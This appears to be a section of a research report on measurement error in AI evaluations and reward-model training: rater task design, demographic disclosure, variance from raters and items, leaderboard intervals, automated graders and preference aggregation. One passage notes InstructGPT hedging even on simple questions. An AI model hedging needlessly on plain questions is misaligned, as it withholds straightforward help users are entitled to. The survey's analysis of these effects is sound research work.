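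The effect of task design is easier to establish than the effect of raters' backgrounds, because researchers can randomly assign raters to different designs. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters from Prolific to versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. The raters labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions and examples.

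| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 percent | 26.8 percent |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 percent | 29.6 percent |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 percent | 28.2 percent |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4 percent | 33.5 percent |
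| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0 percent | 31.8 percent |

The share of tweets that raters labeled offensive varied by 7.4 percentage points across the arrangements, and the share they labeled hate speech varied by 6.7. Both shares were lowest when the two questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this arrangement is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. In the last two arrangements, raters applied each label more often when it came first, perhaps partly because they were tired by the time they reached the second. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), raters also labeled more tweets as hate speech when that question came first (46.6 percent) than when it came second (39.3 percent).

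Kern and colleagues also compared the most common label for each tweet across arrangements and found only moderate agreement. This is weaker evidence, because each label came from three people, and another three using the same screen would also have disagreed with the first three about many tweets.

The arrangement had some effect on models trained with these labels. Kern and colleagues trained a language model on the labels from each arrangement and tested it on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) of 77.2 percent, and the others scored between 79.2 and 80.2. However, models did no better on labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others, so they probably didn't learn very different criteria for what is offensive.

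A perfectly representative pool of raters would not remove the effects of the rating screen's design. A developer who redesigns the screen between two versions of a model might report a 7-point change in the rate of harmful responses even if both versions produce them equally often. Using the same screen for both versions largely avoids this, as long as the layout affects ratings of each about equally.

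Survey researchers have studied such problems for decades, which is the main argument for using their methods in AI. Stephanie Eckman and Frauke Kreuter, two of the experiment's authors, had earlier studied how people give false answers to make a survey shorter. Survey researchers also know that "forbid" and "allow" versions of the same question get different answers, that many people choose the first acceptable option instead of the best one, and that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. A rating task is a questionnaire, often about opinions, and the people answering it are usually in a hurry. Developers could therefore borrow standard precautions, such as testing questions on a few people first, randomising the order and publishing the exact screens.

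Harvey and colleagues argue from measurement theory that a team should first define the concept it wants to measure, then turn it into questions, apply them, and check whether the answers are reliable (whether repeating the measurement gives the same result) and valid (whether they capture the concept). Many teams check only how well raters agree, but raters can agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way. In Coyne's scheme, agreement is an even worse test when raters report a community's views or vote as members of the public, because there is no reason to expect them to agree.

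Wording also affects which role raters think they have. In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" suggests that raters are an extension of the company, while asking whether most people would find a response offensive suggests that they are providing evidence about a community. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the response at all invites them to exercise authority. The same person could answer these three questions differently without contradiction. If the instructions ask only for helpful and harmless responses, some raters may apply the company's standard and others their own, and the developer will average the two. Coyne presents this as a likely cause of low agreement and calls for experiments on how instructions change judgements.

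### What papers disclose about their raters

Readers can judge a pool of raters only if researchers describe it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing, the field that studies language models. The papers were published between 2018 and 2025 at leading conferences and in a journal. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of each task. On a test set of 41 other papers, its answers matched the team's final labels about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

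About 90 percent of the tasks had information on where the raters came from, and 86 percent had the number of items. Only 34 percent had usable published guidelines, 24 percent had information on raters' language skills, and 19 percent had any mention of training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also report that 86.5 percent had information on raters' expertise, but this figure appears to include every task that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Without those, about 47 percent of all tasks had a stated level of expertise, based on their counts.

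Demographic details were much rarer. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with information on raters' ages rose from 0.8 to 7.3 percent, on gender from 1.0 to 8.3 percent, and on political orientation from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. These percentages leave out vaguer descriptions, because the extraction rules counted a demographic trait only if the paper gave figures. On the other hand, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". Papers that emphasise human raters probably describe them better than others do, so the true rates may be lower.

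The share of tasks done by crowdworkers also fell, from 47 percent in the earlier period to 25 percent in the later one. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32 to 53 percent, and the papers' own authors did about a tenth of the later tasks. These raters may be more careful than crowdworkers, but they are even less likely to resemble the public.

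In 2022, the organisers of these conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards, with no clear jump. Studies that used raters to evaluate a model's output disclosed less than studies that used them to build a dataset. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and bias, where raters' backgrounds matter most, were not better reported overall.

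Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that such papers describe raters' age, gender, country and politics where relevant, but warn against collecting sensitive data without need. Politics was a far stronger predictor than race in the first study by Sap and colleagues. Readers could check whether a pool leaned to one side for at most 15 of the 2,667 tasks.

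## Uncertainty from both raters and items in model evaluations

Suppose 20 raters each judge the same 200 chatbot responses, and half of their 4,000 ratings are "unsafe". The ordinary formula, with n = 4,000, gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty can easily be several times larger, because the ratings come from only 20 people and cover only 200 responses.

### Why 4,000 ratings are not 4,000 observations

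The ordinary formula assumes independent answers, but two ratings that share a rater or an item are not independent. A very strict rater shifts 200 ratings towards "unsafe", and an unusually alarming response shifts up to 20. In the extreme case, where each rater gives the same verdict on every response, the study contains only 20 independent observations, no matter how many responses the raters see.

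A study in which every rater judges every item has a crossed design. Each rating is the sum of four parts: the overall average, a rater effect (how much more often than average this person says "unsafe"), an item effect (how much more often than average people call this response unsafe) and a residual. The residual contains everything else, such as one person's particular reaction to one response, or a slip of the mouse. Averaging all the ratings averages the rater effects over 20 people, the item effects over 200 responses and the residuals over 4,000 ratings. Hence:

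variance of the average = rater variance / raters + item variance / items + residual variance / (raters × items)

A single yes-or-no rating has a variance of 0.25 when the overall share is 50 percent. Suppose 0.03 of that comes from differences between raters, 0.10 from differences between items and 0.12 from the residual. The raters' personal rates of saying "unsafe" then have a standard deviation of 17 points. With 20 raters, 200 items and 4,000 ratings, the formula gives a variance of 0.03/20 + 0.10/200 + 0.12/4,000, or 0.00203, for the estimated share. The standard error is the square root, 0.045, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 8.8 points. The effective sample size is 0.25/0.00203, or about 123, which accounts for random variation from raters and items but not for selection bias.

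| Design | Ratings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters judge all 200 items | 4,000 | 8.8 points |
| 20 raters judge all 400 items | 8,000 | 8.2 points |
| 40 raters judge all 200 items | 8,000 | 7.0 points |
| 400 raters judge 10 of 200 items each | 4,000 | 4.8 points |
| 4,000 raters judge one item each, all different | 4,000 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the raters helps more than doubling the items because the rater term makes up about three-quarters of the variance. With 20 raters, the margin would be 7.6 points even with unlimited items. The last two rows show that the developer can often reduce the margin with the same number of ratings by recruiting more raters and giving each fewer items. That is fairly easy on a crowdworker platform, although every new rater has to learn the instructions.

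The problem doesn't go away in very large datasets. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) analyses 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films, and warns that random variation from customers and films can make the uncertainty much larger than if the ratings were independent. If these had been yes-or-no ratings with the variances above, spread evenly over customers and films, the ordinary margin of error would be 0.01 points and the correct one 0.47. The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples customers and films separately and keeps the ratings that the chosen customers gave to the chosen films, so the results vary as they would with new customers and new films.

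The three variances differ a great deal between tasks, but a researcher can estimate them from a pilot study in which several people judge the same items. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a tutorial on experiments that sample both people and items, people account for 29 percent of the variance and items for 6 percent, so the number of people matters most there too.

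Even the 8.8-point margin of error is based on the assumption that the developer drew both raters and items at random from the populations of interest. If the raters are volunteers, it is a modelled margin of error. Items can also suffer from selection bias, for example if staff wrote the 200 prompts themselves and thought mainly of dangers they had already heard about.

### When a term drops out

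The margin depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is only about these 200 items, such as a fixed set of prompts that a regulator requires every company to use, the item term is removed and the margin is 7.7 points. If the claim is only about these 20 raters, the rater term is removed and the margin is 4.5 points. That would be appropriate if the raters were a company's entire policy team, in the role that Coyne calls extension. If the claim is only about these raters and these items, the margin is at most 1.1 points, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the same people would answer differently on another day.

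Developers often leave a source of variation out of their intervals but make the same claim about a model's performance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives the example of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computing tasks. Its leaderboard calculates intervals from repeated runs of the same tasks, so they describe performance on those tasks only. The published intervals do not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added variation from the choice of tasks and from the software through which a model works on them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI also resamples only a model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

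### Clustered standard errors

Shared items cause the same problem in automated tests with no human raters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts a remedy from the social sciences to tests with related questions like these.

A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between scores on questions about the same passage. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the researcher multiplies one score's distance from the overall average by the other's. They add up these products, counting each pair twice, divide the total by the square of the number of questions, and add the result to the ordinary variance of the average. If the scores within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the variance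 barely changes. If the scores rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. When all the scores within each passage are identical, the result is the same as if each passage were a single question.

For Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on the reading test DROP, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. Based on the ratio of the variances, DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

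Miller's clusters are groups of questions. Human ratings are clustered in two overlapping ways, because each rating belongs to both a rater and an item. In the example of 20 raters and 200 items, clustering by item alone would give a margin of about 4.5 points and clustering by rater alone would give 7.7, while a method that accounts for both gives 8.8. A mixed-effects model can do this by estimating the variance from each source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that such a model gives the same answer as Miller's formula if scores are equally correlated within every cluster. If some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, the model applies a single average correlation to all of them, while Miller's formula uses the actual scores.

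Miller also assumes that the questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen collection of possible questions. This is the superpopulation idea that statisticians use for opt-in surveys, applied to items, and it has the same weakness. Few benchmark authors sampled their questions from a larger set, so the standard error applies to other questions only if those resemble the ones the authors happened to write or collect.

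### Comparing two models on the same items

A developer comparing the safety of two models can cancel much of the variation from raters and prompts by pairing, or having the same raters judge both models' responses to the same prompts. A strict rater is then strict with both models, and both have to respond to the prompts that invite dangerous answers.

Suppose each model's unsafe rate has the variances used above. If separate groups of 20 raters judge each model on separate sets of 200 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is 12.5 points. Now suppose the same raters judge both models on the same prompts, and the correlation between models is 0.8 for rater effects and 0.5 for item effects. The rater variance of the difference is 2 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.012, and the item variance is 2 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.10. The residual variance doubles to 0.24. The margin falls to 6.7 points.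 Most of the remaining margin comes from raters who are stricter with one model than the other and from prompts that only one model handles well. Pairing can't remove this variation, and it doesn't show whether the difference would hold for other raters.

Miller also recommends pairing for automated tests and calls the gain "free", because models tend to do badly on the same questions. The benefit is larger than he states. In his example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, he says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his own formula gives a half. He also calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five, but with the correct variance about 730 are enough.

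Evidence from human raters supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 machine translation systems. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), pairs of English–Chinese raters scored 0.29 when they ranked the systems on single documents and 0.85 when they used all the documents they shared. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater, and also recommend equal workloads, which many crowdworker platforms don't enforce. If one of 20 raters does half the work and the others share the rest equally, the rater term is as large as it would be with 3.8 raters sharing the work equally.

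### More raters or more items

Most developers have a fixed budget for ratings, and researchers disagree about how to spend it. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated different ways of spending it. For each item, the simulator sets a probability for every possible answer, such as a 70 percent chance that a person says "toxic", based on real datasets. It then draws answers for the human raters and two models. Model A uses the same probabilities as the humans, while model B uses those probabilities with some random noise added. The simulations varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, to find which combinations are enough to reliably detect that model A is better.

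The best balance between raters and items depended on how the researchers scored the models. Accuracy counts a model as right on an item if its most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. This measure usually worked best with one or two raters per item and as many items as possible. Total variation measures how far the model's whole spread of answers is from the raters', so 51 percent "toxic" counts differently from 95 percent. It worked best with many raters per item. With probabilities modelled on the DICES safety ratings, accuracy needed 1,000 ratings at one rater per item, while total variation needed 500 at 80 raters per item.

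*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a general audience, concludes that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can suffice. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but less so for estimating an average. With 80 raters per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. That is enough in the simulation because it adds noise to model B on every item. A real model may be worse on medical questions and better on legal ones, and six conversations would not reveal that. In all five datasets, the simulated confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with eight or fewer raters per item, so even for that measure, whether the recommendation applies depends on whether the aim is to detect a difference or to state a precise margin.

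The simulator is also limited because it treats every answer as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real ratings in two ways. One method picks items and then picks raters separately for each item, which discards information about which raters are strict. The other picks a set of raters and keeps them for all the items. They could compare the two methods on DICES because all its raters judged every conversation.

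Keeping track of which rater gave each rating weakened the evidence at every budget compared. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy (the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on two of the eight measures, both of which compare the whole range of answers. It stayed the same on five others, and the eighth, precision, no longer detected the difference between the models at any budget. The largest number tested was 100, so the true optimum may be higher. When the models were made more alike, accuracy failed to separate them even with 50,000 ratings, whereas 25,000 had been enough when raters' identities were ignored.

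They also analysed a dataset of social media comments in which the same few crowdworkers had rated each batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Riley and colleagues recommend the opposite. They repeatedly drew small studies from their translation ratings and checked how often a second study agreed with every significant difference in the first. For the same number of ratings, one rater per item and twice as many documents gave more stable rankings than two raters per item. They caution that tasks with a different balance of noise may need a different design.

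The variance formula explains most of this disagreement. If the number of ratings and the number of raters are both fixed, a second rating of the same item doesn't reduce the rater term or the residual term, whereas rating a new item would reduce the item term. One rating per item is therefore best for estimating an average score. In a crossed design like DICES, however, the number of raters per item is also the total number of raters, so an apparent need for more ratings per conversation may partly be a need for more raters in the study. A developer can meet that need by giving each person fewer items. Many ratings per item are necessary for studying disagreement among raters, and a few are useful for catching careless raters.

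### What a leaderboard's interval covers

Public leaderboards can collect far more votes than any study with paid raters. LMArena's Chatbot Arena scores models from its visitors' votes, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64 percent of the time.

According to Messing, the published intervals cover only variation from sampling items, where an item is one match between two models. They describe how much the scores would change if the same kinds of visitors brought the same kinds of prompts again. Repeated votes from one visitor add less information than the same number of votes from separate people. If 500 people cast 20 votes each, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1) as it would be for independent votes. The margin of error for the 10,000 votes is then 1.7 percentage points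 instead of 1.0.

Because the person who votes also writes the prompt, volunteers select both the raters and the items. Suppose model A beats model B on 60 percent of programming prompts and 45 percent of all others. If programmers like the site and 40 percent of its prompts are about programming, A wins 51 percent of the votes. If only 10 percent of the prompts in ordinary chatbot use are about programming, A should win 46.5 percent. With 40,000 votes, the margin of error is 0.5 points, so the interval around 51 percent excludes the correct figure of 46.5 percent. Separate rankings by subject help, but programmers may also judge answers to other questions differently from everybody else. Since each prompt normally gets one vote, from its author, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether an unusual result comes from the prompt or the person.

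The top models are often so close that very few votes decide their order. Messing cites Huang and colleagues, who changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena by removing 0.003 percent of the votes.

The intervals also don't account for companies testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. If 27 versions are equally good, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors too high, at the edge of a 95 percent interval. Messing estimates this advantage at 10 points on the site's scale for a model with 3,464 votes, and at 45 points in a smaller dataset with a median of 163 matches per model. Outsiders can't easily correct for it because LMArena appears to remove private matches from the data it releases.

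### Automated graders calibrated on human ratings

Many developers use an automated grader, a language model that rates responses in place of human raters. They calibrate it by adjusting its instructions or threshold until its ratings match a set of human ratings. Any selection bias in the human ratings carries over to the grader. Suppose crowdworkers flag 20 percent of a chatbot's responses, while its users would flag 30 percent. A developer who calibrates the grader on the crowdworkers' ratings and runs it on a million responses will report about 20 percent, with a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points. Checking the grader against more ratings from the same crowd will seem to confirm the figure.

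The choice of grader adds variance of its own, which the formula for crossed designs can include by treating each grader as a rater. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between these judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17 percent. In his safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small. (The organisation that publishes the benchmark funded his salary for the work.)

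In a test by Messing using Chatbot Arena matches, the usual 95 percent intervals became less reliable with more data. Messing calculated each interval from one judge with one wording of its instructions, then checked whether it contained the average over three judges and five wordings. It did reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the one judge's opinion. Using several judges helps, but it doesn't correct a bias that they share. Messing notes that checking whether the judges are right requires outside data, such as human labels.

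Prediction-powered inference combines many automated verdicts with a few human ones. Suppose an automated grader compares two models' answers to 10,000 prompts and picks model A on 58 percent. People and the grader both judge a further 500 prompts, and people pick A on 51 percent of these while the grader picks it on 57 percent. The grader picks A 6 points more often than people do, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 6, or 52 percent. Its variance is the variance of the grader's verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the difference between human and grader verdicts divided by 500. If people and the grader disagree on 10 percent of the 500 prompts, the margin of error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human ratings alone.

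The method doesn't require an accurate grader, but a poor one won't reduce the margin of error. In Messing's data, even the combined judges agreed with individual voters on only 72.5 percent of matches, excluding ties. With that much disagreement, the simple version of the correction would have a larger margin of error than the human ratings alone. Refined versions avoid this by giving the grader less weight.

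The method requires that the prompts with human ratings be a random sample of the same population as the other prompts, or that the researcher know each prompt's chance of selection. The researcher must also keep the human ratings used for the correction separate from those used to tune the grader, or the grader will look more accurate than it is. The standard formula treats the human ratings as independent. If 20 people supply 25 of the 500 ratings each, and their personal rates of preferring A have a standard deviation of 7 points, the margin of error is about 4.2 points rather than the formula's 2.9.

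Accounting for uncertainty from both raters and items does not correct for unrepresentative raters. If the raters are crowdworkers, who prefer A 52 percent of the time, the method estimates that 52 percent, even if the target population would prefer A only 46 percent of the time.

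## What rater selection does to reward-model training data

Training a reward model on preference comparisons from unrepresentative raters builds their preferences into the chatbot, whereas using the same raters to evaluate it only produces a wrong figure that somebody can correct later. How far the chatbot departs from what its users would prefer depends partly on who the raters are and how much of the data each one supplies.

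### Two rater pools from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the researchers screened candidates. Each candidate flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers preferred people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and listed the cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The question about cultural groups partly replaced selection by demographic group, which the researchers could not use for legal reasons. In Coyne's terms, screening raters for agreement makes them an extension of the designers.

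Only 19 of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three-quarters were under 35, and they included about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans. The researchers state that the group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

Anthropic's researchers used American crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). They invited Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification, and roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers screened them by checking their writing instead of their labels, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses well. Those who passed joined a list of "select" workers for the rest of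 the project, and the researchers hired others through Upwork. They left the workers largely free to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers' choices matched the researchers' about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| | General workers (115 people) | Select workers (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 16 percent | None |
| White | 82 percent | 68 percent |
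| Black | 9 percent | 4 percent |
| Hispanic | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| College degree or higher | 64 percent | 71 percent |

The Hispanic figures represent one person in each group. Choosing people for their writing may well have improved the conversations, but those the researchers kept were younger and somewhat more educated than the rest.

### What companies disclose now

Companies have published much less about their raters since then. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired and trained its raters. The documents run from the 2022 papers to the 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4. Most of the information came from the early papers.

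For GPT-4 and later OpenAI models, Chalkidis found nothing more about who the raters were. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 list the kinds of task and mention the outside platforms that engage the workers, much like its later system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta reported 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report the number of raters or their demographics. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference comparisons. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing about how the companies selected raters.

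The information available in 2026 still has large gaps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, September 2026) notes that public sources typically don't report whether the same people do safety labelling and preference ranking, or how vendors assign the work. A company that publishes nothing may still have a well-chosen pool, but outsiders can't check. They also can't tell how much the human comparisons matter, because companies increasingly train on judgements that other models generate.

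### How a mixed pool becomes one score

The formula given earlier for the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is called the Bradley-Terry model. If p is the share of raters who prefer A, the best-fitting scores satisfy:

score of A − score of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The formula does not account for who the raters are. Suppose group 1 prefers A 90 percent of the time and group 2 prefers it 20 percent of the time. In a pool that is 80 percent group 1, the share for A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20, or 76 percent, which gives a score gap of 1.15. If the target population is split evenly, the share should be 55 percent and the gap 0.20. If group 1 is only 40 percent of the population, the share is 48 percent and B should have the higher score, as it should whenever group 1 is below about 43 percent.

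Collecting more comparisons from the same pool doesn't correct the estimated gap. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95 percent interval is 1.15 plus or minus 0.15. With 100,000, it narrows to plus or minus 0.015, so the developer becomes more certain of a gap nearly six times as large as the one in the evenly split population.

The next stage of training can magnify the error. Developers usually reward a language model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for the ideal outcome, in which training multiplies the odds of answering A instead of B by e^(score gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The last column below assumes a λ of 0.2 and a model that starts out giving only answers A and B, equally often.

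| Group 1's share of the raters | Raters who prefer A | Score gap | How often the trained model answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 76 percent | 1.15 | 99.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 55 percent | 0.20 | 73 percent |
| 40 percent | 48 percent | −0.08 | 40 percent |

Actual training only approximates this outcome, and a stronger penalty would make the percentages less extreme. But with the unbalanced pool, the model almost stops giving an answer that 45 percent of an evenly split population prefers. Even with a balanced pool, it gives the majority's answer at a higher rate than the majority's share of the population.

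### Majorities, stakes and strategic answers

When raters compare more than two responses, the highest-scoring one isn't always the one a majority would choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward models rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on each response's average win rate against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random.

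For example, suppose 55 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time. B beats A only 45 percent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 72.5 percent. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored highest, so the result depends on which responses the developer generates as well as on who rates them.

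Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters may have reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 percent in this example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45 percent and A would win. Paid crowdworkers rarely have a stake in the outcome, but a volunteer with a political cause might.

Comparisons also leave out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to provide less of it. If 80 percent of raters have high incomes and gain 1 unit of benefit from other content, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units from the grant information, the average benefit is 0.8 for the other content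 and 2 for the grant information. The reward model still scores the other content higher by ln(80/20), or 1.39. A representative sample would produce the same result if 80 percent of users had high incomes.

### When a few raters supply most of the data

About 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early data, which shows how much the makeup of a set of comparisons can differ from that of the people who made them. Bai and colleagues weighted every comparison in the final dataset equally, so a worker who made 400 comparisons counted 16 times as much as one who made 25.

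If 20 of 100 raters make 400 comparisons each and the other 80 make 25 each, the 20 prolific raters supply 8,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. If they choose the longer response 70 percent of the time and the others choose it 50 percent of the time, longer responses win 66 percent of all comparisons. Weighting each comparison by one divided by the number its rater made counts each person equally and lowers that share to 54 percent. The score gap between a longer and a shorter response then falls from 0.66 to 0.16.

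Weighting by person can also make the estimate more precise, although weighting usually makes estimates less precise. When every comparison counts equally, the differences between these 100 raters add as much variance as they would among 31 raters with equal workloads. Suppose differences between raters contribute 0.03 to the variance of a single choice, as in the earlier example of safety ratings, and everything else contributes 0.22. The margin of error is then 6.2 points when each comparison has equal weight and 3.8 points when each person does, compared with 1.0 from the ordinary formula. None of these margins accounts for selection bias.

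A developer could also limit how many comparisons each person makes. Ouyang and colleagues similarly limited prompts to 200 per customer. But limiting comparisons could leave gaps in the data, because a reward model has to cover thousands of subjects and prolific raters may be the only people who have rated some of them.

The number of comparisons can also be misleading because many come from the same person ranking responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and one contractor ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled such pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. However, most comparisons were each judged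 by only one contractor, so the data could not show where contractors disagreed on them.

### Whose opinions reward models score highly

Researchers can test a finished reward model by having it score the possible answers to survey questions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) did this with seven openly available reward models. One set of 493 questions came from Pew Research Center's surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle scored every answer option, converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent, and measured how close these shares were to each group's actual answers.

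Agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with all participants in the PRISM dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings on the Pew questions. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worst.

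Part of this pattern may come from the method. If a reward model gave every answer the same score, it would favour none of them, but Elle's method would treat the scores as an even split of opinion. The model would therefore match a group that splits 55 to 45 better than one that splits 90 to 10. People with extreme political views probably give less divided answers, which would explain their poor match without any bias against them. Three of the seven models also came from the same organisation, OpenAssistant, which makes the consistency between models less impressive.

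Elle's tests of stereotypes gave less consistent results. One dataset has questions such as who probably planted a bomb, a Christian or a Muslim, with "unknown" as a third option. Some models tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, and others the "unknown" one. A developer who uses an off-the-shelf reward model should therefore test that particular model.

### Raters, base model, instructions or prompts

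Elle's results don't show how much of a reward model's opinions come from its raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and the opinions in that text may survive the later training. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train several reward models from the same base model, with the same prompts and instructions, changing only the raters. They could then repeat this with a different base model or different instructions.

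Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the remaining group. The researchers also hired other raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and these raters ranked the finished models in a similar order.

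Both results suggest that these contractors' preferences were not very unusual among contractors. They don't show that the general public shares them, because all the raters came from the same vendors and accepted the same kind of job. If everyone in such a pool likes long, polite answers more than other people do, a reward model will predict new contractors' choices well and still be wrong about everybody else's.

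The instructions given to raters also affect the training data, and recruiting a random sample of the public would not change them. InstructGPT sometimes hedged even on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. They also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

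The prompts also came from a selected group. Most of InstructGPT's prompts for comparisons were from customers trying OpenAI's models. The company had admitted many of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which favoured people in their networks. Over 96 percent of the data was in English. In Anthropic's project, the crowdworkers wrote the prompts and chose the responses, so the same selection affected both. Some raters today may also be submitting a chatbot's opinion, which would add another model's preferences to the data.

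### A hypothesis about tired or distressed raters

Even a representative pool could produce biased comparisons if the work changes how people judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain may start to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional approval. If these raters make a fraction f of the comparisons, and strain makes them δ more likely to choose such a response, the share of all comparisons favoring it rises by f × δ. With illustrative values of 20 percent for f and 15 percentage points for δ, the share rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, that adds 0.12 to the score gap.

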